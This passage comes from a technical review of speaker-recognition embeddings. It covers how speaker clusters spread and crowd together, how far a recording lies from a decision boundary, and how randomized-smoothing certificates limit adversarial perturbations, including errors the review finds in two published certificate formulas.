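$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Six speakers with centroids at (±2, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1) have variances of 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3 along the three axes. The variances add up to 2, and so do their squares, so the effective dimensionality is 2²/2 = 2, although the centroids occupy three dimensions. If all six were at distance one from the origin, it would be 3. When centroids are about equally far from their mean, the typical size of the cosine between two of them, measured from that mean, is about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, so the measure also roughly indicates their spacing.

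A hub is an embedding that is a near neighbour of unusually many others. To look for hubs, researchers count how often each embedding appears among the nearest neighbours of the others, then calculate the skewness of the counts, which is high when a few counts are much larger than the rest. With five points on a circle and one at the centre, the centre is the nearest neighbour of all five, so the counts are 5, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a skewness of 1.6. Chance alone would produce a skewness of about 1 if each embedding in a large collection were assigned one neighbour at random.

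### How far one person's recordings scatter

Ulgen and colleagues measured their variance ratio, which uses only the variance of the distances to the centroids, on VCTK as well as on the extended VoxCeleb1 list. These are the results for ECAPA-TDNN with and without sub-centres:

| Training | VCTK ratio | VCTK EER | VoxCeleb1 ratio | VoxCeleb1 EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class vector per speaker | 0.42 | 1.71% | 0.66 | 1.46% |
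| 10 sub-centres, T = 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.47% | 0.65 | 1.33% |
| 10 sub-centres, T = 1 | 0.45 | 1.50% | 0.82 | 1.15% |
| 20 sub-centres, T = 1 | 0.47 | 1.55% | 0.91 | 1.21% |

The same encoder has a much lower ratio on VCTK than on VoxCeleb1, so the recordings affect the ratio at least as much as the training does. Yet error rates are higher on VCTK. The ratio is also not consistently related to the error rate across encoders. The encoder with the lowest ratio made the fewest errors on VCTK, but the two with the highest ratios made the fewest on VoxCeleb1.

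Changes in speaking style can widen a speaker's cluster much more. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) cites an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which ten female voice actors performed the same text in five character styles. ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate was 2.60 per cent when both recordings were in the same style and 25.10 per cent when the styles differed.

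Kato's study covers 1,168 Japanese voice actors, using 56,568 clips of three to four seconds. Most clips come from demo recordings on agency websites, which demonstrate an actor's range from narration to character voices. Identification errors were about 23 times as frequent as for professional speakers reading neutrally in a studio. When the comparison recordings included falsetto and whispering, errors were only 2.6 times as frequent. In relative terms, most of the difference therefore comes from the range of each actor's voice, though falsetto and whispering are a rough substitute for acting.

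Emotion probably has a similar effect. Ulgen and colleagues name it as a source of within-speaker variation, but their ratios combine it with everything else that differs between recordings.

The recording session also matters. Kato checked whether each clip's most similar clip came from the same speaker. For ECAPA-TDNN, it came from someone else 13.3 per cent of the time. But the clips are consecutive pieces of longer files, so the correct match was often from the same performance, a few seconds earlier or later. When Kato excluded the speaker's other clips from the same file, the error rate rose to 38.5 per cent. Files can differ in style, microphone and processing, and this test doesn't separate their effects.

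These clusters can't be round. In a round cluster, a centroid should be a better reference than any single recording, because averaging cancels random scatter. With about 500 speakers, ECAPA-TDNN misidentified 11.3 per cent of clips when it compared them with individual clips, but 53.2 per cent when it compared them with centroids, so over half of the clips lay in another speaker's identification cell. Kato averaged only each actor's first eight clips, about half a minute of speech, so many of these centroids probably represent one style or one file, a weakness that ordinary enrolment shares.

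Borodin and colleagues, who adapted ReDimNet2 to a wider range of recording conditions, attribute some of this patchiness to the channel, meaning the microphone, room and compression. They write that recordings of one speaker over different channels form sub-clusters. They used this idea to motivate a new search method but didn't measure the sub-clusters directly. The method finds the recording most similar to a starting recording, averages their embeddings and looks for the recording closest to that average. It then averages the starting embedding with that of the latest match and repeats the search, so it can follow a cluster that extends in one direction. On a collection of YouTube speech, the method raised the share of correct matches among the top results from 70.2 to 72.2 per cent. This is weak evidence for sub-clusters, since averaging would also reduce random scatter in a round cluster.

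For a more direct test of compression, they made 26 degraded versions of the VoxCeleb1 test recordings, using telephone codecs, MP3, filters and noise, and calculated a single equal error rate for all of them together. The public ReDimNet2 encoder had an error rate of 1.60 per cent on four-second windows of the original recordings and 7.21 per cent on the degraded versions. After further training on seven collections, with similar degradations included, the rates fell to 0.35 and 1.99 per cent. The error rate on the degraded recordings was then 5.7 times the rate on the originals, up from 4.5 times before the training.

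Short recordings scatter more because the encoder has less evidence to average. Li and Lee (2026), in *U³-xi*, build on a model that makes this explicit. It estimates a precision $L_t$ for each frame, which is the inverse of the frame's variance, and combines these with a prior precision $L_p$ to get the variance of the whole recording's representation:

$$L^{-1} = \Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t + L_p\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

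If all frames are equally reliable and the prior is negligible, a clip a quarter as long has four times the variance and twice the typical deviation. Real speech doesn't follow this exactly, because neighbouring frames overlap and share much of their information. Noise has a similar effect to shortening the clip. When Li and Lee added progressively louder noise to a 60-second recording, the estimated precision of the frames fell. Masking parts of the spectrogram also lowered it.

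### Crowded neighbourhoods and hubs

Kato tested eight encoders on the voice actors. The table shows how often the most similar clip came from the right speaker, and the skewness of the neighbour counts.

| Encoder | Main training speech | Right speaker first | Hub skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | English, VoxCeleb | 80.0% | 3.6 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | English, VoxCeleb | 86.7% | 2.5 |
| ReDimNet-B2 | English | 92.6% | 2.2 |
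| CAM++ | Mandarin | 92.6% | 2.2 |
| x-vector | Japanese YouTube | 69.4% | 1.5 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Japanese voice actors | 97.3% | 2.2 |
| WavLM with a verification layer | English | 27.3% | 1.4 |
| HuBERT, average of layers | Japanese television | 65.9% | 1.9 |

Kato doesn't treat HuBERT and WavLM as properly configured speaker encoders. HuBERT is a self-supervised speech model without a verification layer, and the WavLM result may reflect how the study pooled the model's output.

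Even accurate encoders placed many clips almost as close to a wrong speaker as to the right one. For ECAPA-TDNN, ReDimNet-B2 and CAM++, the best right match and the best wrong match differed by less than 0.02 in cosine similarity for 5.4 to 8.6 per cent of clips. For the encoder trained on voice actors, the share was about 1.9 per cent. A cutoff of 0.02 isn't meaningful for the weaker encoders, some of which produce scores only within a narrow range.

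The voice-actor encoder has the same basic architecture as the ordinary ECAPA-TDNN, so its advantage probably comes largely from its training speech. At least 21 per cent of the actors in the study were also in its training set, but it did nearly as well on the others, with errors on 2.8 per cent of their clips compared with 2.1 per cent for the actors in the training set. Training also affects which speakers the encoder crowds together. Among the 458 actors for whom agencies published a gender, the ordinary ECAPA-TDNN misidentified 24.5 per cent of women's clips and 6.3 per cent of men's. The voice-actor encoder misidentified 2.1 per cent of women's clips and 2.9 per cent of men's.

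One threshold doesn't suit clusters of such different sizes. The best threshold for an individual actor ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 on ECAPA-TDNN, equivalent to caps reaching 53 and 41 degrees from their centres. With a common threshold, 63 per cent of the actors had more than 20 per cent of their genuine recordings rejected, and 47 per cent had a false-acceptance rate above 20 per cent.

To see which speakers were confused with each other, Kato linked each clip to the most similar clip by another actor. The links tended to stay within groups of speakers. Modularity, which is higher when a network divides into distinct groups, was 0.42, compared with 0.12 after random rewiring that preserved each speaker's number of links. Confusion was also often mutual, with 44 per cent of the links between speakers running in both directions, compared with 6 per cent after rewiring.

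The evidence for individual hubs is much weaker. Skewness was between 1.4 and 3.6 for all eight encoders, but it didn't remain significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. For the voice-actor encoder, it fell from 2.2 to 0.90 when the data were restricted to agency recordings in MP3 format. Kato also claimed that whole speakers acted as hubs, but later withdrew the claim. The skewness across speakers was 1.44, but the unequal number of clips per speaker was enough to produce 1.45, since an actor with more clips has more chances to be someone's nearest match.

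Hubs do not explain the identification errors either. On a separate test, one standard correction reduced the voice-actor encoder's skewness from 0.75 to 0.28 but barely changed the errors. Speakers with many close neighbours are therefore more likely to belong to a crowded group than to be a lone hub.

Either arrangement makes an average false-acceptance rate misleading. If one speaker in a hundred matched half of the others and no other pairs matched, the average rate would be about 1 per cent, but that speaker's own rate would be 50 per cent. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) found the same kind of problem in image recognition, where setting a threshold from all pairs of different identities in a calibration set produced false-acceptance rates up to 2.87 times the intended one. Pairs that share an identity are not independent, so a large number of pairs can make an estimate seem more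 precise than it is.

### Distance in the encoder and similarity to the ear

One might expect the crowded speakers to be the ones who sound alike. Chen and colleagues extended their comparison of ECAPA-TDNN with listeners' ratings to all 35 of their combinations of model and loss, using 16,905 pairs of recordings by different speakers. They then checked whether the combinations with lower equal error rates agreed better with the listeners.

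The correlation between error rate and agreement with listeners was only 0.07 across the 35 combinations. Within individual architectures it ranged from −0.68 to 0.61, and none of these values was statistically significant. Four publicly available encoders with low error rates also agreed poorly with listeners.

Effective dimensionality predicted agreement with listeners much better, with a correlation of −0.95. Encoders that spread speakers over fewer directions agreed better with listeners. Effective dimensionality ranged from 18.3 for a ResNet with the prototypical loss to 98.3 for ECAPA-TDNN with AM-softmax. By the approximation above, the typical cosine between two speakers falls from 0.23 to 0.10 over that range. Encoders with high effective dimensionality place nearly all speakers at close to right angles to one another, which leaves little room to represent one pair as sounding more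 alike than another.

Chen and colleagues then retrained ECAPA-TDNN with shorter embeddings to see whether this would improve agreement with listeners. With AM-softmax, shortening the embedding from 192 numbers to three raised the correlation with listeners from 0.08 to 0.74, but also raised the equal error rate from 1.62 to 20.5 per cent. People verifying speakers in the same collection have an error rate of 17.7 per cent, so the encoder's error rate also moved closer to that of human listeners. Lengthening the embedding to 512 numbers changed almost nothing.

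Dimensionality is only part of the explanation, though. AM-softmax with 32 numbers had an effective dimensionality of 23.9 and a correlation of 0.25 with the ratings, compared with 27.1 and 0.40 for the prototypical loss. The loss evidently affects more than the number of directions, and most of the 35 combinations differ in the loss.

In a small study by Hayashi and colleagues, which Kato describes, listeners did poorly at judging whether acted voices came from the same speaker, though an encoder separated the pairs easily. The listeners were 798 fans of an online performer. ECAPA-TDNN gave similarities of about 0.47 for the same speaker and 0.18 for different speakers. When neither voice was familiar, the listeners had a d-prime of −0.71, so they called different speakers the same more often than they recognised the same speaker. When the pair included the performer they followed, d-prime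 was 0.46. The study used one performer and one trial per condition, so the exact values don't mean much, but it gives reason not to assume that voices an encoder places close together also sound similar to people.

### Recordings that start near a boundary

For a system that compares a recording with one reference embedding per speaker, the gap between two similarities gives a boundary distance. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the references and $S_A$ and $S_B$ the recording's similarities to them, the angle $\varphi$ to the boundary between A and B satisfies

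$$\sin \varphi = \frac{S_A - S_B}{\|r_A - r_B\|}.$$

When the similarity between the references is 0.5, the denominator is 1. A gap of 0.02 then gives an angle of 1.1 degrees, and a gap of 0.3 gives 17.5 degrees.

Recordings can start this close because they resemble their own speaker too little or another speaker too much. A short or noisy clip, an unusual speaking style, or a different microphone from the one used at enrolment tends to reduce the similarity to the right speaker. In verification, such a recording is close to the edge of its own speaker's acceptance region, so a small change in its embedding may be enough to get it rejected, though it isn't necessarily closer to being accepted as someone else. Impersonation is easier starting from recordings of people in the same crowded group as the target, especially if the encoder was trained on few voices like theirs.

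The number of enrolled speakers also matters, because each additional centroid can shrink the existing cells. In Kato's study, ECAPA-TDNN's identification error rose from 7.0 per cent with 100 actors to about 14 per cent with 1,100. Some natural recordings of people who are not enrolled match an enrolled speaker without any perturbation. Kato compared 756 clips from 65 freelance actors who were not enrolled with the centroids of about 1,100 actors who were. With ECAPA-TDNN, 48.9 per cent of the clips matched at least one enrolled actor, and often several, at the threshold where the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for enrolled actors were equal. The voice-actor encoder matched 17.5 per cent of the clips to at least one enrolled actor.

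These studies measure where the embeddings of natural speech lie, but not how quickly an embedding moves when someone deliberately changes the recording. Differences in that speed can make a recording far from a boundary easier to push across it than one nearby. Suppose one recording's embedding lies 1 degree from a boundary and can move at most 0.5 degrees for each 0.001 of change per sample, while another's lies 15 degrees away but can move 30 degrees for the same change. If both rates stay constant, the first needs a perturbation of 0.002 to cross the boundary and the second needs only 0.0005.

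## What the mathematics says about crossing a boundary

The comparison between the two recordings, one starting 1 degree from a boundary and the other 15, follows from a general inequality. Let $d$ be the boundary distance, here the smallest angle through which an embedding must turn before the decision changes. Let $K$ be the local sensitivity, the largest turn per unit of change in the input. As the attacker moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the embedding traces a path no longer than $K\|\delta\|$, so changing the decision requires

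$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{d}{K}.$$

This holds for any norm, as long as $K$ is defined with the same norm. $K$ must be the largest sensitivity anywhere within the perturbation budget, because an encoder can respond weakly at the original recording and strongly a short distance away. The result is only a minimum, because the attacker needs a larger change if the steepest direction turns the embedding along the boundary rather than across it.

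Clustering affects $d$ but puts no limit on $K$. With a verification threshold of 0.4, the cap reaches 66.4 degrees from the target's centroid. If the embedding of another person's recording lies 80 degrees from the centroid, it must turn 13.6 degrees to enter the cap. If the sensitivity is 2 degrees for each 0.001 of change per sample, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.0068. Applying that change to every sample of speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 17 decibels, and the noise is heard as an obvious hiss. If the sensitivity is 40 degrees for each 0.001, a change of 0.00034 may be enough, and the ratio is 43 decibels.

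Better clustering might put the impostor's embedding at a right angle to the centroid, so it would have to turn 23.6 degrees to reach the boundary. This would multiply both minimum changes by 1.7, whereas the two sensitivities differ by a factor of 20.

Training can't push the clusters, on average, much more than a right angle apart. The sum of $N$ unit vectors has a squared length of at least zero, so the average cosine between different centroids is at least $-1/(N-1)$. With 1,000 speakers that is −0.001, barely past a right angle. Even neural collapse, in which training shrinks each class to a point and spaces the points evenly, only reaches this limit, whereas the embedding's sensitivity to input changes has no comparable limit.

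A stricter threshold also moves the boundary farther from an impostor's embedding. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026), a study of voice agents with many users, used thresholds of 0.4752 for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.6131 for ReDimNet2, each set to accept 2 per cent of impostors. Those thresholds give caps that reach 61.6 and 52.2 degrees, so an embedding at 80 degrees would have to turn 18.4 or 27.8 degrees to cross the boundary. These figures don't rank the encoders, because each has its own scale of scores. A small cap also makes the system more likely to reject genuine users as their voices drift. ReDimNet2 rejected 5.19 per cent of genuine recordings made within a day of enrolment and 12.96 per cent of those made 365 to 450 days later.

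### A tiny loss and a steep direction

An encoder with excellent clusters and high sensitivity is easy to construct. Let $u$ be a pattern of 48,000 samples with a Euclidean norm of one, spread evenly over the recording $x$. We choose a pattern that hardly occurs in speech, such as one near 8 kHz, where speech has little energy. Suppose the component $u \cdot x$ is typically about 0.001 in the training recordings. We then modify a well-trained encoder to turn every embedding by an extra $100\,(u \cdot x)$ degrees towards speaker B.

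The embedding of a training recording turns by about 0.1 degrees. If its cosine was 0.9 to its own class vector and 0.4 to the only other class vector, the AM-softmax loss with a scale of 30 and a training margin of 0.2 rises from 0.000123 to at most 0.000133. Noisy copies don't expose the problem either, because random noise of 0.001 per sample also has a component of about 0.001 along $u$. But an attacker who changes every sample by 0.001, matching the sign of each change to the corresponding entry of $u$, gets a component of 0.219. This turns the embedding by 21.9 degrees, which is more than enough to enter the cap.

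The example shows only that an encoder can have such a direction despite a low loss and a good error rate. Real encoders may not have one, and nobody would build one in deliberately.

### Random noise and directed changes

A directed change can affect a single similarity score up to 219 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does. Its advantage in moving the whole embedding depends on how many directions the embedding can move in. An embedding of 192 numbers on the unit sphere can move in only 191 independent directions, so for small changes the encoder responds to at most 191 independent patterns in the waveform. A small change at right angles to all of them leaves the embedding where it was. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all 48,000 directions of the waveform, so on average at most 0.4 per cent of it falls on those patterns.

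If $\kappa_1 \ge \kappa_2 \ge \dots$ are the encoder's sensitivities to these patterns, in Euclidean norm, noise with a standard deviation of $\eta$ per sample typically moves the embedding by $\eta\sqrt{\sum_i \kappa_i^2}$. A directed change with the same total energy can move it by $\kappa_1 \eta \sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The ratio is

$$\frac{\kappa_1 \sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \kappa_i^2}}.$$

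For three seconds of speech, the ratio is at least 16, when all 191 sensitivities are equal, and at most 219, when only one is above zero. For impersonation, only movement towards the target counts, and the ratio for small changes is again 219.

With a directed sensitivity of 40 degrees per 0.001, random noise of 0.001 would typically turn the embedding only 0.18 degrees towards the target. If that rate stayed constant, turning it 13.6 degrees would take noise of about 0.075 per sample, which is louder than the speech. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) tested random perturbations on image models that classify by nearest centroid, and even the undefended models withstood them. Testing with random noise is therefore almost useless for measuring $K$.

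### Limiting sensitivity by averaging

A successful attack gives a lower bound on $K$, but proving an upper bound is much harder. The logarithm in a mel spectrogram is very steep near silence, and dividing an embedding by its length is steep when the length is small. Multiplying the worst-case bounds of all the layers usually gives a number too large to be useful. Layers designed to preserve distances avoid this, but *RetrievalGuard* (2022), a study of image search, describes networks made of them as hard to train.

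Randomized smoothing gets round the problem by replacing the encoder $f$ with its average over many noisy copies of the recording:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\,f(x+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each sample receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker moves $x$ by much less than $\sigma$, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps the old one almost completely, so the average can't change much, however erratic $f$ is.

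*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, credits the first certificates of this kind to Lecuyer and colleagues in 2019. They were for classifiers. If the two highest average class probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the answer can't change within a Euclidean radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.01, this certified radius is 0.0128. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, had used smoothing as a practical defence for x-vector systems, but without certificates.

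Pautov and colleagues extended the certificates to embeddings. They proved that if every output of $f$ has length one, $g$ changes by at most $L = \sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$ per unit of change in the input, or about 80 when $\sigma$ is 0.01. Dividing the distance from $g(x)$ to the boundary by $L$ gives a certified radius. This is the inequality from the start of the section with a known denominator. However, distances are now measured in straight lines, because $g(x)$ is an average of unit vectors and usually lies inside the sphere.

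In general, the bound can't be lower. *RetrievalGuard* gives a one-dimensional example in which $f$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The sensitivity of $f$ is infinite there, but averaging turns the jump into a continuous rise whose steepest slope is exactly $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$.

Once $\sigma$ fixes the sensitivity, how tightly the embeddings of noisy copies cluster determines the certified radius. If these embeddings scatter widely, their average is short and lies close to the boundaries.

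### A certificate for speaker identification

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, applied the method to speakers with a sharper bound. Let $c_1$ be the centroid nearest to $g(x)$ and $c_2$ the second nearest, both of length one. They define

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\langle g(x),\, c_1 - c_2\rangle}{2\|c_1 - c_2\|}, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\varphi).$$

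Without its factor of two, the fraction is the distance from $g(x)$ to the boundary between the two speakers. On that boundary, $\varphi$ is one half and the radius is zero.

The formula comes from applying the same expression to a single noisy copy, with $f(x+\varepsilon)$ in place of $g(x)$. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and its average over the noise is $\varphi$. Of all functions with values between 0 and 1 and a given average, a step from 0 to 1 has the average that can fall fastest as $x$ moves. For a step, the average is $\Phi(t/\sigma)$, where $t$ is the distance from $x$ to the step, so it reaches one half only after $x$ moves by $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\varphi)$, and no other such function reaches one half with a shorter move.

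In the ideal case the noise has no effect and $g(x)$ lies on its own centroid. If $\theta$ is the angle between the centroids, the boundary distance is $\sin(\theta/2)$, and

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sin\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

This case gives the right scale, although no useful encoder reaches it exactly, because Gaussian noise can very rarely produce any waveform, including someone else's speech. The table uses a $\sigma$ of 0.01 and three seconds of speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05. The last two columns describe a perturbation as large as Korzh and colleagues' radius, spread evenly over the samples.

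| Angle between centroids | $\varphi$ | Radius, Korzh and colleagues | Radius, Pautov and colleagues | Change per sample | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.629 | 0.0033 | 0.0032 | 0.000015 | 70 dB |
| 60° | 0.750 | 0.0067 | 0.0063 | 0.000031 | 64 dB |
| 90° | 0.854 | 0.0105 | 0.0089 | 0.000048 | 60 dB |

The radius roughly triples from the first row to the last, so greater separation helps. But even at a right angle, the certificate covers an average change per sample of only about one and a half levels of a 16-bit recording, where one level is 0.000031. A perturbation of 0.001 per sample has a Euclidean norm of 0.219, about 21 times the largest radius in the table.

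Louder smoothing noise would increase the certified radius in proportion. To certify a norm of 0.219 at a right angle, $\sigma$ would have to be 0.21, and the encoder would have to recognise speakers in noise 12 decibels louder than their speech. The noise is much larger than the perturbation it certifies against because each of the 48,000 samples gets noise of size $\sigma$, while the certified radius is about $\sigma$ for all the samples together.

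The table's column for Pautov and colleagues follows their derivation, which divides by the distance between the centroids. The formula printed in their theorem divides by the square of that distance. The printed formula gives only 0.0063 for centroids at a right angle. It gives the same value for centroids 30 degrees apart, which is about twice what the proof supports. Korzh and colleagues used the printed formula in their comparison and found a marginal improvement in all tests, part of which may come from the error in the formula.

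### The second-nearest centroid can be the wrong one

The step argument proves that $g(x+\delta)$ stays closer to $c_1$ than to $c_2$. Korzh and colleagues' theorem states that $c_1$ remains the nearest of all the centroids, which doesn't follow. As with natural recordings, the distance to the boundary with speaker $k$ is the gap between the embedding's similarities to $c_1$ and $c_k$, divided by the distance between those centroids, $\|c_1 - c_k\|$. The second-nearest centroid has the smallest gap, but the boundary with another speaker can be nearer if that speaker's centroid lies farther from $c_1$.

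In one example, three speakers have centroids at $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0.98, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and $g(x)$ is $(0.5, -0.4, 0.3)$. The dot products of $g(x)$ with the centroids are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.3, so the second speaker is the runner-up. However, $g(x)$ is 0.45 from the boundary with the second speaker, because the first two centroids are close together and $g(x)$ lies well to one side of both, and only 0.14 from the boundary with the third. With a $\sigma$ of 0.01, the published formula gives a radius of 0.0059, while the correct calculation for the third speaker gives 0.0018.

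An encoder's answer can change within the published radius. Suppose its output depends only on the component of the waveform along one fixed direction. Below a threshold the embedding is $(0.91, -0.40, -0.11)$, and above it the embedding is $(-0.11, -0.40, 0.91)$. If the recording's component starts 0.0025 below the threshold, averaging over the noise gives exactly the $g(x)$ above. Raising the component by 0.0025 changes the average to $(0.4, -0.4, 0.4)$, which is equally close to the first and third centroids. Any larger increase changes the answer to the third speaker, and 0.0025 is less than half the published radius.

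The repair is to calculate $\varphi$ for each of the other centroids and use the smallest value. The algorithm already estimates the distance to every centroid, so this adds little computation. Pautov and colleagues' certificate also uses only two centroids and needs the same correction.

How much the error matters depends on how unevenly the centroids are spaced. The true boundary distance is at least the computed one multiplied by $\|c_1 - c_2\|$ and divided by the largest $\|c_1 - c_k\|$. If the runner-up is 60 degrees from $c_1$ and no centroid is more than 90 degrees away, the true distance is at least 71 per cent of the computed one. In the ideal case, where $g(x)$ lies on its own centroid, the runner-up always gives the nearest boundary. The formula is least reliable for recordings at the edge of a crowded group like those Kato found among voice actors.

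### What the experiments certified

Korzh and colleagues tested two encoders, ECAPA-TDNN and one from Pyannote, a toolkit for working out who speaks when. The Pyannote encoder takes the raw waveform instead of a mel spectrogram. They enrolled 1,118 VoxCeleb speakers with five recordings each, then identified three-second clips from 118 speakers, using a $\sigma$ of 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies. Without smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN identified 95.0 per cent of clips correctly and the Pyannote encoder 88.3 per cent. Smoothing raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate from 0.34 to 0.89 per cent and the Pyannote encoder's from 1.17 to 1.40 per cent.

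The algorithm estimates $g(x)$ from samples because nobody can compute it exactly. It calculates a confidence interval for the distance to each centroid and keeps adding noisy copies until the intervals separate the two nearest centroids from the rest. If it reaches the maximum number of copies first, it abstains. A similar procedure by Pautov and colleagues abstained on 1.2 to 3.8 per cent of images. The final radius uses a lower confidence bound on $\varphi$.

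Certified accuracy is the share of clips that the system identifies correctly with a certified radius above a given value. For the standard settings, Korzh and colleagues plot it only up to a radius of about 0.004. Rounding a three-second recording to 16 bits introduces an error with a norm of about 0.002, so these guarantees cover perturbations only up to about twice that size.

Increasing $\sigma$ from 0.005 to 0.05 extended the certified radii but lowered accuracy. Enrolling more speakers, up to more than 7,300, reduced certified accuracy. Using five enrolment recordings instead of one helped, but adding more beyond a certain number hardly changed the results.

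Longer clips also had higher certified accuracy at a given radius. Part of this gain is illusory, because spreading the same Euclidean norm over more samples changes each sample less. A seven-second clip would need a radius 53 per cent larger than a three-second clip to allow the same change per sample. Korzh and colleagues doubt that any certificate of this type can guarantee a fixed change per sample regardless of length.

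They give the confidence level too little attention. Their formula bounds the probability that the algorithm errs at $1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}$, where $K$ is now the number of enrolled speakers. With their defaults of $\alpha = 0.001$ and 1,118 speakers, the bound is 67 per cent. The actual error rate is probably far lower, because the intervals are conservative, but a guarantee shouldn't rest on that. Dividing $\alpha$ by 1,119 would lower the bound to 0.1 per cent and make the intervals about 1.4 times as wide. Certified accuracy barely changed when they varied $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.0001, so the correction would probably reduce it only slightly.

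The Pyannote encoder, with or without smoothing, withstood perturbations far larger than the certified radii. The tests used levels up to 1 for projected gradient descent and 10 for random noise, while the certified radii were a few thousandths. The smallest perturbation that would change the result lies somewhere between the certified and measured values, because an attack may miss it and the certified radius is calculated for the worst encoder that could have produced the same average. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks exist and might bring the measured results closer to the certified ones.

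Some of the gap arises because the certificate discards information. Korzh and colleagues mention that smoothing class probabilities gives larger radii than their method, but they prefer theirs because it doesn't require such probabilities. An identification system can estimate them, however, by assigning each noisy copy to its nearest centroid and counting the assignments. If 10,000 copies are all assigned to the same speaker, that speaker's true probability is at least 99.93 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The radius is then $3.2\sigma$, or 0.032, and a single count covers the boundaries with every other speaker. This radius is about three times the best value in the table, but only about a seventh of the 0.219 norm.

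Certification is also slow, taking about 30 seconds for the Pyannote encoder and 120 for ECAPA-TDNN. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) describes the same approach as infeasible for a large speech recogniser, which would have had to process each sentence tens of thousands of times. A system that skips the averaging and uses $f$ directly has no guarantee.

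### Verification and other gaps

Korzh and colleagues state that their method can't certify verification directly, because it compares the two nearest centroids, while verification uses one centroid and a threshold. An embedding can be safely closer to A's centroid than to any other and still lie just inside the edge of A's cap or B's.

The step argument extends to this case, however. Suppose the system averages the similarity to the claimed speaker's centroid $c$ over the noisy copies and accepts if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A single similarity lies between −1 and 1, so adding one and halving it gives a number between 0 and 1. The decision then can't change within

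$$R = \sigma\left|\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\langle g(x), c\rangle}{2}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\tau}{2}\right)\right|.$$

The impostor at 80 degrees has an average similarity of 0.174. With a threshold of 0.4, a $\sigma$ of 0.01 gives a radius of 0.0031, which is a change of 0.000014 per sample, or less than half a 16-bit level.

Each certificate applies to one recording. Another recording by the same person, made a minute later, needs its own calculation and may have a much smaller radius. The certificates also cover only additive changes of limited size. A cloned voice isn't a slightly altered version of an existing recording, and Korzh and colleagues note that their method doesn't protect against it. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) describes a similar gap for synthetic speech detectors, whose existing certificates generally can't account for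 new speech generators.

### Noise on the waveform and noise on the features

A certificate also depends on where the noise is added. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, compared adding noise to the waveform with adding it to the log-mel spectrogram. They tested classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds, not speaker encoders, but the preprocessing is much the same.

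For environmental sounds with a $\sigma$ of 0.02, smoothing the spectrogram certified 68.42 per cent of clips with some positive radius, compared with 65.53 per cent for smoothing the waveform. The radius in the first case measures changes to the spectrogram, which an attacker who edits the recording doesn't control directly. A small change to the waveform can be a large one in the spectrogram. Raising the amplitude of a frequency band in a near-silent frame from 0.0001 to 0.001 increases the logarithm of its energy by 4.6, while adding the same 0.0009 to a band with an amplitude of 0.1 increases it by only 0.02. A radius in spectrogram units therefore gives no direct limit on how much the waveform can change without affecting the classification.

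Radii for waveforms can mislead too. With a $\sigma$ of 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 for both collections. That is about $3.2\sigma$, the most that 10,000 noisy copies can certify, so the match has little to do with the classifiers. The corresponding signal-to-noise ratios were 83.98 decibels for the keywords and 90.97 for the environmental sounds. Park and colleagues had scaled all clips to the same level, so the seven-decibel difference comes from clip length, which was one second for the keywords and five for the environmental sounds. Even with the largest $\sigma$ they tried, the median certified perturbation of a keyword was 66 decibels below the recording.

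Processing recordings after adding the noise can also weaken certification. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy keyword recordings to the range from −1 to 1, the share with a positive certified radius fell from 92.25 to 80.05 per cent. The clipping changed the waveform 272 times as much as the noise did. Their ratios imply a root-mean-square level of about 1, so the clipping cut off large parts of the sound. It would remove far less from quieter recordings. The certificate remains valid after clipping, but it applies to the classifier with clipping included. For a speaker encoder, the guarantee would hold only if the deployed system clipped and rescaled its recordings in the same way.

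## White-box experiments: moving one recording into another speaker's region

White-box attacks, which follow the encoder's own gradients, show that real encoders can be highly sensitive to small changes.

### Early attacks

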